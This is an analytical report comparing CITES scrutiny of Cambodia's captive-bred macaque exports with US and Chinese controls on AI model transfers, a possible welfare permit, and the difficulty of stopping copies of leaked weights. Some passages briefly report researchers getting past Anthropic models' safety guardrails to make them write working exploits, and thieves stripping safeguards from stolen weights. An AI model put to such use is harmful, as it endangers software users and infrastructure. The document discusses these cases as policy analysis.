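Long-tailed macaques are small Southeast Asian monkeys that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. Demand rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, when China also stopped exporting them. Cambodia became a major supplier, mostly of animals declared as captive-bred.

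The US Fish and Wildlife Service spent five years investigating Cambodian macaque farms. According to a PETA (2025) letter about CITES's leadership, the agency's evidence showed that farms had laundered tens of thousands of wild macaques. In November 2022, US prosecutors charged Cambodian wildlife officials and people from a breeding company, Vanny Bio, with supplying wild monkeys under permits that falsely described them as captive-bred. A Miami jury acquitted one of the officials, Masphal Kry, in March 2024.

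The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove their case against Kry. It doesn't settle whether the farms laundered monkeys, the question CITES then took up.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Animals Committee selects Cambodia's macaques for the captive-trade review |
| July 2024 | The Committee keeps the case open |
| February 2025 | The Secretariat proposes a suspension, and the Standing Committee puts off a decision |
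| June 2025 | The Secretariat and the Committee's chair visit Cambodia |
| November 2025 | The Secretariat proposes ending the review, while a separate compliance process continues |
| October 2026 | The Secretariat reports little progress in that process |

The United States had asked in CITES's *Exceptional case for inclusion of species-country combination* (2023) for the species to be reviewed. It later gave the Secretariat information from its investigation, including an analysis of how many monkeys the farms could have bred. So although the trial failed, evidence from the investigation reached the body that could suspend the trade.

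#### Too many births?

In February 2025, the Secretariat argued for suspending Cambodia's trade in long-tailed macaques, largely because five of the six registered farms reported more young than seemed biologically possible. Mongabay's *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025) says the Secretariat also wanted Cambodia to keep logbooks of births and deaths and to test the monkeys' parentage. But importing countries opposed the suspension, according to Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025), and exports remained legal.

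That June, the visiting team saw four farms owned by three companies and concluded that the reported births were feasible. Some of the odd figures came from inconsistent counting. Some farms listed only "active" breeding females, so a resting female that returned to breeding looked like a new arrival. Others did not record a birth until the infant was weaned.

The farm with the high birth rates had records for individual animals. Its analysis of 1,300 females gave an average interval of 9 to 11 months between births, which it attributed to early weaning and to keeping one male with several females. That works out at

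12 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.1 to 12 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.3 births per female per year,

or roughly 1,400 to 1,700 births a year from those females.

These records are much better evidence than the monthly totals that Indonesian reptile farms copied from one report to the next, and they persuaded the Animals Committee. But the farm compiled them, and the team came at Cambodia's invitation. Evidence that a farm could have bred its exports also doesn't prove that it did. The three largest farms had begun DNA tests to identify each monkey's father, which could provide more direct evidence if someone independent collected the samples.

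The team also learned that Cambodia had allowed farms to take monkeys from the wild after officially ending the practice in 2010. A 2018 permit covered 2,000 "problem" animals from public areas. A 2021 permit covered 1,500 more, or 16% of the estimated population in those areas, and farms had collected about 200 of them. The team saw no need for further captures because the farms already had enough animals.

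Cambodia's agriculture ministry insists that the country exports farm-raised monkeys, as it did in *Spokesperson*, an April 2025 report by the state news agency AKP. That may be consistent with the capture permits, because a farm may lawfully add a few wild animals to its breeding stock. But Cambodia seems to think monkeys caught in public areas are not wild. Flynn (2026), in *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*, reports that the Secretariat has explained "on several occasions" that such monkeys are wild.

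#### A case that closed and stayed open

In November 2025, the Secretariat proposed removing Cambodia from the captive-trade review because it considered the questions about births and wild capture answered. It left questions about legal origin and enforcement to the treaty's general compliance procedure, Article XIII, and issued six recommendations under that procedure.

NABR's *CITES Standing Committee Issues Assessment of Long-Tailed Macaque Monkey Breeding Practices* (2025), a statement from the US research industry, welcomed the finding that Cambodia's customs procedures were "well-coordinated". In Rise for Animals' *CITES sides with industry*, the group Action for Primates complained that within months the Secretariat had gone from proposing a suspension to proposing an end to the review. Rise for Animals also reports that US authorities have closed their investigations and returned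 1,296 seized macaques.

In its next assessment, in October 2026, the Secretariat found too little evidence that Cambodia had fully carried out any of the six recommendations. It had asked for copies of all the export permits, to check whether they listed each monkey's identity number, but received only five samples. It also wanted to know what happened to the monkeys' numbered neck tags. Farms are supposed to have these destroyed after export, because a dealer could put a used tag on a wild monkey to pass it off as captive-bred. According to Flynn, the tags were often loosely attached to the cages instead, and Cambodia had postponed its switch to microchips from 2026 to 2028.

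The Secretariat concluded that it "cannot confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption in the trade. A ministry spokesman replied that "unproven claims do not constitute fact". Both statements are fair, and they show the weakness of a system in which the exporting government holds most of the evidence.

### Decisions in Samarkand and Geneva

CITES members held their most recent full conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 24 November to 5 December 2025. The most important decision on captive-bred claims came at a Standing Committee meeting the day before the conference opened. *CITES CoP20*, by the campaign group Born Free, reports that the Committee removed restrictions on farmed macaques from Laos and Cambodia. For Cambodia, this presumably means the end of the captive-trade review, because the Committee had never agreed to suspend Cambodia's exports.

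The proposed changes to the review itself were modest. The Animals Committee wanted its short species studies to cover threats to the wild population that supplied the breeding stock. It also proposed a database to track cases, if outside donors would pay for it. According to CITES, the Secretariat had concluded "once again" in early 2025 that the procedure needed no further overhaul. The conference also led to a wider study of rules for animals "not of wild source", which depends on outside money too.

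In 2026 the work moved back to the committees, and the Animals Committee met in Geneva in July (Stroud 2026, *Sweating for Wildlife at the 34th Meeting of the CITES Animals Committee*). The Secretariat had proposed that Benin, Mali, Togo, Kazakhstan and Jordan send updates on their open cases in time for that meeting.

The Standing Committee had Cambodia's poor progress report to consider when it met from 2 to 6 November. ATC News' *CITES strengthens wildlife trade controls, anti-trafficking measures at Geneva meeting* (2026) describes decisions aimed at strengthening regulation and enforcement but mentions no ruling on Cambodia.

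### Obsolete, or just slow?

Nature Needs More, a campaign group quoted by The Canary, calls the permit system archaic. It argues that the risk of fraud is high and the lack of real-time reporting enables "massive abuses of the legal trade system". The record supports much of this. The review starts from trade statistics that are already old and depends on donors, and replies can take years. Importing countries that want the animals also have a say in whether to suspend the trade.

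The argument that the review works is that exporters respond to it. Uzbekistan gave up a code its farms did not qualify for, Egypt stopped exporting, and Nicaragua answered detailed questions about its frog farms to the Animals Committee's satisfaction. Laos's lobbying suggests that suspensions hurt. None of this shows whether traders caught fewer wild animals, and some of the exporters might have changed course anyway. Still, Uzbekistan's correction and Egypt's zero quota are hard to explain without the review, since both resulted from its questions.

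On this evidence, the review works reasonably well when a government is willing to answer and its own figures show that it made a mistake. It works badly when a government doesn't respond, or when the figures are plausible but may be false. Electronic permits would speed up reporting, as the critics want, but would do little to catch plausible false figures. The evidence missing for Cambodia's monkeys is a permanent mark on each animal from birth and DNA from its parents, in records that someone other than the farm can check.

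## What would an AI transfer permit control, and what rules exist now?

CITES applies when an animal crosses a border, and it is usually clear whether one has. It is less clear whether an AI model has crossed a border, because a company can let foreigners use or control a model without sending them a file. Anyone drafting a transfer permit would first have to decide which acts it covers.

The United States and China have made the main attempts so far to control model transfers. The US government issued a licensing rule for model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered one developer, Anthropic, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. In October 2026 China proposed licences for its most powerful models, and it already requires companies to register some transfers. These measures all serve security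 or trade aims, and none deals with how a holder treats a model.

### Six acts that might count as a transfer

The table shows how the two 2026 measures would treat each act. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the wording of the American order.

| Act | Does anyone new hold the weights? | US order of June 2026 | China's draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to someone abroad | Yes | Licence | Licence, if the model is on the restricted list |
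| Publishing the weights | Yes, everyone who downloads them | Probably a licence, because foreigners could download them | Automatic licence, or none if the weights are already public |
| Storing the weights on a foreign server | Only if someone besides the owner can get into the server | Probably a licence | Licence, which can be automatic if the company owns the cloud |
| Giving foreign staff access at home | Only if their job lets them copy the files | Licence, even for the developer's own employees | Not listed |
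| Selling the company that owns the weights | Yes, in effect | Probably a licence if the buyer is foreign | Registration, if control passes abroad |
| Offering hosted access | No | Licence | None |

The two governments disagree most about hosted access. The American order covered it and the Chinese draft leaves it out.

In *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, Rong (2026) describes how China blocked the sale of the company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Manus became well known in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August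 Manus said it was independent again.

Meta would have gained control of the technology by buying a company in Singapore. A permit that covered only file transfers would not have applied to the purchase. A research institute at Fudan University called the company's manoeuvre "bath-style" expansion abroad, presumably because the company washed off its Chinese origin before the sale. Wildlife traders similarly obscure where animals come from by sending them through a third country.

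### Three aims for a permit

A permit should cover different acts depending on what it is for.

If a government only wanted to know who holds a model, it would need a register in which holders report each domestic or foreign transfer, but officials would not need to refuse any transfers. Hosted access could stay out of the register because it creates no new holder. The register would become incomplete once a developer published the weights.

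A government might instead want to keep the model from unapproved holders. It would then need the power to refuse transfers, and security rules as well, because permits don't prevent theft. If officials are worried about what people can do with the model, they may also want to control hosted access. A foreign intelligence service might use a hosted model to write a program for breaking into computers without holding the weights.

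The third possible aim is decent treatment of a system that may be sentient. The permit would then have to regulate what a holder does with the model, and apply to the original developer as well as to later recipients. If a model is available only through hosted access from its developer, every request still makes it run, so almost everything it does for customers, and anything it experiences while doing it, happens without any transfer of weights.

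If a developer gives a model's weights to a laboratory in the next city, export controls normally do not apply, because the weights have not left the country or reached a foreigner. A register should record the transfer. A regulator issuing welfare permits would have to check how the laboratory plans to use the model, and would have had to check the developer's plans earlier.

### The American rule on weights

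The January 2025 rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It covered closed weights, which the developer has not published, if training the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also applied US export law to weights produced in other countries if the data centre that produced them used controlled American technology, such as advanced chips. The weights remained subject to that law after someone trained the model further or compressed it into a smaller file, so a holder could not escape the rule by making minor changes.

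Some recipients did not need an individual licence. A company based in a country on a favoured list could receive the weights in most of the world if it stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines. It could not store them in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

If a customer from outside the favoured countries rented computing power to train a model covered by the rule, the cloud company was also supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked liability for helping to break the law.

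The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. It did so formally 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about foreign companies' use of advanced American chips. According to the Bureau, the 2025 rule "has never been enforced". The rule is therefore useful as a detailed design, but it provides no evidence of how many developers would have applied or whether officials could have recognised a false application.

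### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before any export or foreign transfer of its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

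According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. Users could then get the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had approval to provide the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and the Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's weekly trade bulletin (2026) listed the revocation.

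The order took effect quickly because one company held the weights and customers used the models over its network. CITES suspensions don't work this way, because importing countries have to apply them shipment by shipment. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American customers also lost access to the models, which was presumably not intended.

#### Is using a model an export?

The government relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

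Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in several respects, most importantly in how it treats access. The Bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The software industry has relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis at the end of June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access. The firm takes this as a sign that the Bureau did not already have that power.

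There is also a dispute over what the department was controlling. The January 2025 rule applied to weights, whereas the June order applied to the models themselves. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the order named no such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered every foreigner in every country, although the military intelligence regulation covers only some countries.

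The government has a reasonable case on the facts, though perhaps not on the law. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. Controlling only the weights would not have addressed that worry, because the danger came from what users could get the hosted models to produce. The pending bill is also weaker evidence against the government's claim of authority than it looks, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

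Even so, the argument against the order seems stronger. The order is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's own opinions, and a rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a worldwide licence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The withdrawal did not settle whether the order was lawful.

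If access to a hosted model is not an export under American law, Congress would have to pass a new law before export officials could regulate hosted models. If it is an export, the same reasoning could extend export rules to many ordinary cloud products that foreigners use.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. Other Chinese laws set out how officials review exports of the restricted technologies, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates the catalogue.

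On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 14 technologies to the country's prohibited list and 26 to its restricted list. Of these 40 technologies, 23 are in AI, and they include chip design, computing clusters and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

According to Rong, a large model would be on the restricted list if it met any one of three conditions:

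- training it took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as its weights
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first two thresholds can give very different results. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in training is about six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters would reach the first threshold after

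10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 trillion tokens.

Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at each step. A model of the same size that used 100 billion parameters at a time would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach the operations threshold. It could therefore be well over the parameter threshold and still well under the operations threshold.

The ranking is less stable than either number. A model could drop out of the top ten because competitors released better ones, even though the model itself had not changed.

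Training data can also determine a model's status, whatever its size. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), an article from a Chinese state-media account, companies could not export a model trained on what China classifies as "core data", and a model trained on less sensitive "important data" would be on the restricted list.

#### Exemptions for public models and hosted access

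The draft exempts technology that is already public, such as open-source releases. That includes most of the leading Chinese models that Rong discusses.

| Model | Size | Are the weights public? | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | In the open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters, but in the top ten | Yes | Exempt |
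| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, adds that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Officials say a company could in practice export such a model as soon as it reported the release. The exemption for public models could give the holder of a closed model a reason to pass it off as a version of a published one.

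These concessions make commercial sense. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* points out that Chinese developers have won users abroad partly by making their models available to download and adapt. Companies had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls before the draft came out.

The draft does not cover hosted access. According to the Ministry of Commerce's answers to journalists (2026), the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so foreigners may use even a restricted model through an app, a website or a direct connection from their own software. The rules also do not cover small versions that run on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but the company can get an automatic licence if the risk is fairly easy to control, as on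 a cloud that it owns.

#### Registration and self-classification

The proposed licences are not yet in force, but companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. They must register before they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its owner or controller become a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases. The duty also covers exports that were already under way when it took effect.

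A company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. This information comes fairly close to a register of who holds a model, but it leaves out transfers within China and anything the recipient does later.

The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether they need to register, much as breeders choose their own origin codes. Some of the exporters' answers are no easier to check than those codes. Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, and outsiders can test what a hosted model can do. But an official cannot read directly from a finished model how many operations were used to train it, or whether its training data included anything the state considers sensitive. Most of that evidence is in the developer's records, or perhaps those of its data centre.

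Developers who plan to publish their models have little reason to lie, because they would get an automatic licence. A company that wants to sell a closed model privately has more reason, and one whose model was trained on core data has the most, because an honest declaration would make the export illegal. Wildlife permits have the same problem with code C, where the most valuable claims are also among the hardest to check.

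Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, registered within a week of the announcement and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing deals. This suggests registration was quick, at least for well-known companies that wanted to comply. The article does not describe officials checking what either company declared. Lawyers who took part in the consultations said companies now wanted clearer instructions for following the rules.

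Public comments closed on 15 November 2026. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the thresholds could still change and the registration duty remains in force.

### What a welfare permit would need

The stated aims of all these rules concern people and states. The Commerce Department cited national security. China's Ministry of Commerce wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions preventing the outflow of core technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with Washington. A welfare permit could reuse parts of these rules but would need several things they lack.

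A welfare scheme would first need a different way to choose models. Operations, parameters and rankings measure a model's size or power, and nobody knows how closely either is related to sentience. A small model with the right structure might matter more than a huge one without it. The scheme would also need a counterpart to the CITES Scientific Authorities to advise on which models might be sentient, though that body would have far less evidence to work with than they do.

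An AI transfer permit would also need a standard of care. An inspector can judge a parrot's keeper by the size of the cage, the food and the bird's condition, but AI models have no agreed equivalent. A permit could limit how many copies a holder runs at once, restrict some kinds of retraining, or require the holder to store the weights instead of deleting them. Each condition rests on a guess about what is good or bad for the model.

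The closest existing provision is the storage condition in the January 2025 American rule, which made a recipient's right to the weights depend on the quality of its facilities. The condition was meant to prevent theft. That would also have given the model's welfare some protection, because a thief is unlikely to follow any standard of care. But a recipient could meet the condition and still treat the model badly.

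Export rules also start too late. They do not require a permit from a developer that mistreats its own model at home, or from a second company in the same country that receives a copy. A welfare permit would have to apply from when a developer first runs a model that might be sentient, and for as long as anyone runs it. China's rule on changes of control would be worth copying, without the requirement that the buyer be foreign, because a new owner can change how the company treats its models. The American rule's coverage of modified weights would also be worth copying, because if a model deserves decent treatment, a slightly retrained copy presumably does too.

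For hosted access, licensing the host would make more sense than the approach the Commerce Department tried. The host decides how many copies run and can cut off a user who abuses the model. Licensing individual users would be very difficult, given that Anthropic could not even separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

The rules on open releases would have to change most. The January 2025 rule did not cover published weights, and China's draft gives new open-source releases an automatic licence. That may be reasonable for a government that wants its country's models to spread. But a welfare permit would have to require a decision before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

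## How much harder is it to police the copying of weights than the movement of animals?

Weights are much harder to police than animals once a copy has leaked beyond its approved holders. Before then, they may be easier to police, because only a few organisations hold the most capable closed models, while South Africa alone has more than 400 parrot farms. The overall difficulty therefore depends largely on how likely the first leak is. The wildlife trade offers little guidance on that, because CITES can lose some animals every year and still achieve much of its purpose.

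### Six properties that CITES relies on

CITES relies on certain facts about animals. Most of these facts do not hold for model weights, so the safeguards that depend on them would weaken or disappear.

| Property | Grey parrot | Model weights | CITES safeguard that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the original leave its place? | Yes, the farm has one bird fewer | No, the holder still has the file | Stock counts, quotas and permits for a single shipment |
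| What does another one cost? | Months or years of feeding and care | Minutes, and almost no money | The breeding-capacity test |
| How big is it? | It needs a crate, air and a carrier | It fits on a pocket-sized drive | Waybills and checks by airlines |
| Must it pass a staffed border? | Usually | No, if it travels over a network | Customs endorsement, import checks and two sets of trade records |
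| Can an inspector see it? | Yes, though not where it hatched | No, if the sender has encrypted it | Comparing the shipment with the permit |
| Can officials seize and return it? | Yes, if it survives | They can seize one copy | Confiscation |

Copying a model leaves the original in place, which is probably the most damaging difference. The inspectors who visited Indonesian reptile farms in 2006 learned a lot from empty cages, but an inspector who visits a data centre after a theft may find every file where it should be. A CITES permit covers a stated number of animals, and the importing country cancels it on arrival, but a company that lawfully receives one copy of a model can make a hundred more without its permit showing anything wrong.

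The breeding-capacity test has no equivalent for copies. It exposed Indonesia's emerald monitor exports because a female lays only about five eggs a year. Training a large model is also limited, by computing power, so a regulator could compare the models a developer says it trained with the computing power it had. But copying a finished model takes almost no computing power, so that check would not show how many copies exist.

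A careful developer encrypts weights before sending them so that anyone who intercepts the file can't use it, but this also makes the file look like random data to an official watching the connection. Customs officers can at least see that a shipment contains a python, even though they often can't tell whether it was farmed or wild.

Trade records would be less useful too. Because Thailand and Kazakhstan each kept their own figures, researchers noticed that Thailand had imported thousands of reptiles that Kazakhstan never reported exporting. If nobody checks a file at a border, both governments will learn about the transfer only from the sender and the recipient, who can agree on what to say.

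CITES requires its members to provide for the confiscation of illegally traded animals or their return to the exporting country. Police can confiscate a drive holding a copied model, but the rightful holder never lost the model, and destroying the drive leaves any other copies intact. If the permits are meant to protect the model's own welfare, it is also unclear whether destroying a copy would count as rescuing it.

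Model weights are easier to inspect than animals in some ways. Unlike a seized animal, a seized drive does not need to be fed, so a laboratory can spend a month examining it. Investigators can also check whether two files are identical by using software to reduce each to a short digital fingerprint, which will almost certainly change if even one of 2 trillion numbers does. If the fingerprints match, the files are the same, which is much better evidence than anyone has for where a parrot was born. A thief can defeat this comparison by altering the copy slightly, so investigators would also need other ways to recognise altered copies.

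### How long does a transfer take?

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move the file in

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Links of that speed are common in data centres. Real transfers are somewhat slower, because other traffic shares the link and some of its capacity goes on addressing and error checks. At 1 gigabit per second, which many homes can get, the transfer would take about four and a half hours.

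Two terabytes is a realistic size for a leading open-weight model, judging by the parameter counts in Rong's article on China's draft rules. The table shows how much the file size also depends on how precisely the developer stores each number, with Meta's 2023 LLaMA for comparison. The bytes per parameter for the two newer models are assumptions.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | File size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
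|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 2 | 0.13 terabytes | Under 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1 | 1.6 terabytes | 21 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | 0.5 | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | 1 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | 2 | 4 terabytes | 53 minutes |

CITES procedures are suited to much slower trade. CITES expects an issuing country to answer a query about a permit within 15 days. In that time, a 10-gigabit link could carry the 2-terabyte file about 800 times, so a permit office would have to stop a transfer before it started.

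The size of the file does give a holder one useful defence. Answers to customers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so a holder can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, the same 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days to get out, which gives security staff some time to notice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own assessment, Anthropic lists ten controls for its weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access.

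### Why the same leak rate does more damage

Suppose CITES covers 10,000 parrots of some species and 2% escape its control in a year. Traders then have 200 illegal parrots to sell, and the other 9,800 remain under control. To supply more buyers, traders have to catch or divert more birds.

Now suppose that 50 organisations hold the weights of a model, and that each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

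1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

One leaked copy can supply everyone who wants the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, notes that a competitor could reuse a stolen model or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever took the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the modified model at scale. If that happened, the other 49 holders' good security would no longer stop anyone from getting the model.

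The figures of 50 holders and 2% are illustrative, and there is no reliable estimate of the true leak rate. Outsiders would struggle to produce one because there has been little external assessment of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It is still useful to see how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Holders | Yearly chance that each one leaks | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance of at least one leak in five years |
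|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 99% |

Cutting the number of holders to a tenth reduces the risk of a leak about as much as making each holder ten times more secure. With 50 holders, lowering the yearly chance of any leak to 1% would require each holder's yearly chance to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Wildlife officials can make steadier progress, because halving the share of parrots that escape control halves the number of illegal parrots.

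An AI permit office would therefore have to consider how many others already hold the weights, whereas a CITES Management Authority can largely ignore the number of other farms when judging whether one farm's parrots are lawful. Each new holder of the weights adds to a risk that all the others share, and the early approvals add the most. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a year, approving a second holder nearly doubles the yearly chance of a leak, from 2% to about 4%, while approving a 51st raises it by less than one percentage point.

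#### Are the leaks independent?

Leaks from different holders are probably not independent. *CloakLM* points out that companies often serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres, so a single failure at a supplier could expose several holders at once. If each holder's own risk stays the same, this makes leaks more likely to happen together, but makes it less likely that any given year has at least one leak.

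Suppose that half of each holder's 2% risk comes from one supplier that all 50 use. There is then a 1% chance that the supplier fails and everyone leaks, and a further risk of about 1% that is specific to each holder. The chance of at least one leak becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.9899⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the whole risk came from the supplier, the figure would be 2%. So 64% is too high if holders have a lot in common, although sharing a poor supplier could raise each holder's risk above 2%.

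Other departures from the simple model increase the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry, and a determined attacker will look for the holder with the weakest security. If 49 careful holders each have a 0.2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 9%. Adding one careless holder with a 20% chance raises it to 27%. Applying the average leak rate of about 0.6% to all 50 holders gives nearly the same total but doesn't show that one holder causes most of the risk.

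#### What a leak means for welfare

A leak does not always make a model's weights public. An intelligence service that stole them would probably keep them to itself, but the theft would still defeat a permit meant to keep the model away from hostile governments.

The calculation is less discouraging if the permit is meant to protect the model itself. The harm then depends on how much the escaped copies run and how their holders treat them. If licensed hosts did 98% of the running and treated the model well, the scheme would be worth having even though it couldn't reach the other 2%. But nobody could measure the unlicensed share, and if the new holder had plenty of hardware, it could grow much faster than smuggled parrots can breed.

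### Encryption software and emailed drawings

Governments have been trying for decades to control intangible exports. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence to send it abroad.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and users outside the United States soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken export law, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

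The rules also depended on the form the program took. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with program code printed in it, but not of a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters later exported its code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software.

Established companies did obey the controls. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, gave foreign customers a version with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with it in eight days. The controls left many law-abiding foreign customers with poor security, while people who wanted strong encryption could get PGP for free. In January 2000 the government relaxed the controls to let anyone who notified officials export published encryption code without a licence.

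This history is better evidence about open-weight models than about closed ones. PGP's supporters wanted it to spread, whereas a company with a closed model wants to prevent that. A good programmer could also write an encryption program from published mathematics, and by the late 1990s companies in many countries were selling such programs. Rebuilding a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, so keeping the file secure achieves more than it would have for PGP.

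Controls on emailed technical data have worked mainly through punishment. In 2009 a court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison. Roth had given Chinese and Iranian students access to data from an Air Force drone project, carried some of it to China and had more emailed there. In 2023 the American company 3D Systems agreed to pay up to about $27 million to settle allegations that it had, among other things, emailed controlled design drawings to China.

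In both cases, investigators had a known organisation with contracts and emails that showed who had sent what. An AI regulator would have the same advantage with an established developer that broke the terms of its permit. Penalties may deter others, but they can't bring the data back. An anonymous person who posts a model online may leave much less to investigate.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known leak of model weights is that of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but others stayed in circulation, and within weeks programmers had adapted the smaller versions to run on laptops. The approval process had controlled only who got the first copies.

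In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks seem to have come from people or organisations that had permission to hold the weights. To prevent them, officials issuing transfer permits would have had to turn these recipients down or deter them with penalties.

Outright theft is harder to document. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

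A widely reported incident in April 2026 involved people using a model, not copying its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had used Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same incident. It says that contractors at data-labelling companies used models outside their assigned work, and that they could access one of those models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks.

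The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Meta had no comparable way to stop people from using LLaMA. If the contractors had copied Anthropic's weights, closing the same security hole would not have stopped the copies from working.

The short list of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, because a theft of weights leaves the originals in place and a government that carried one out would have good reason to keep quiet. Even the contractors' access came to light through an outside tip. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", in the same category as malicious changes to them. The definition is sensible, but a company can act only on thefts it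 notices.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

In a report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the five levels usually used to measure the security of model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and many dishonest insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are for holders that expect attacks by states, and level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations.

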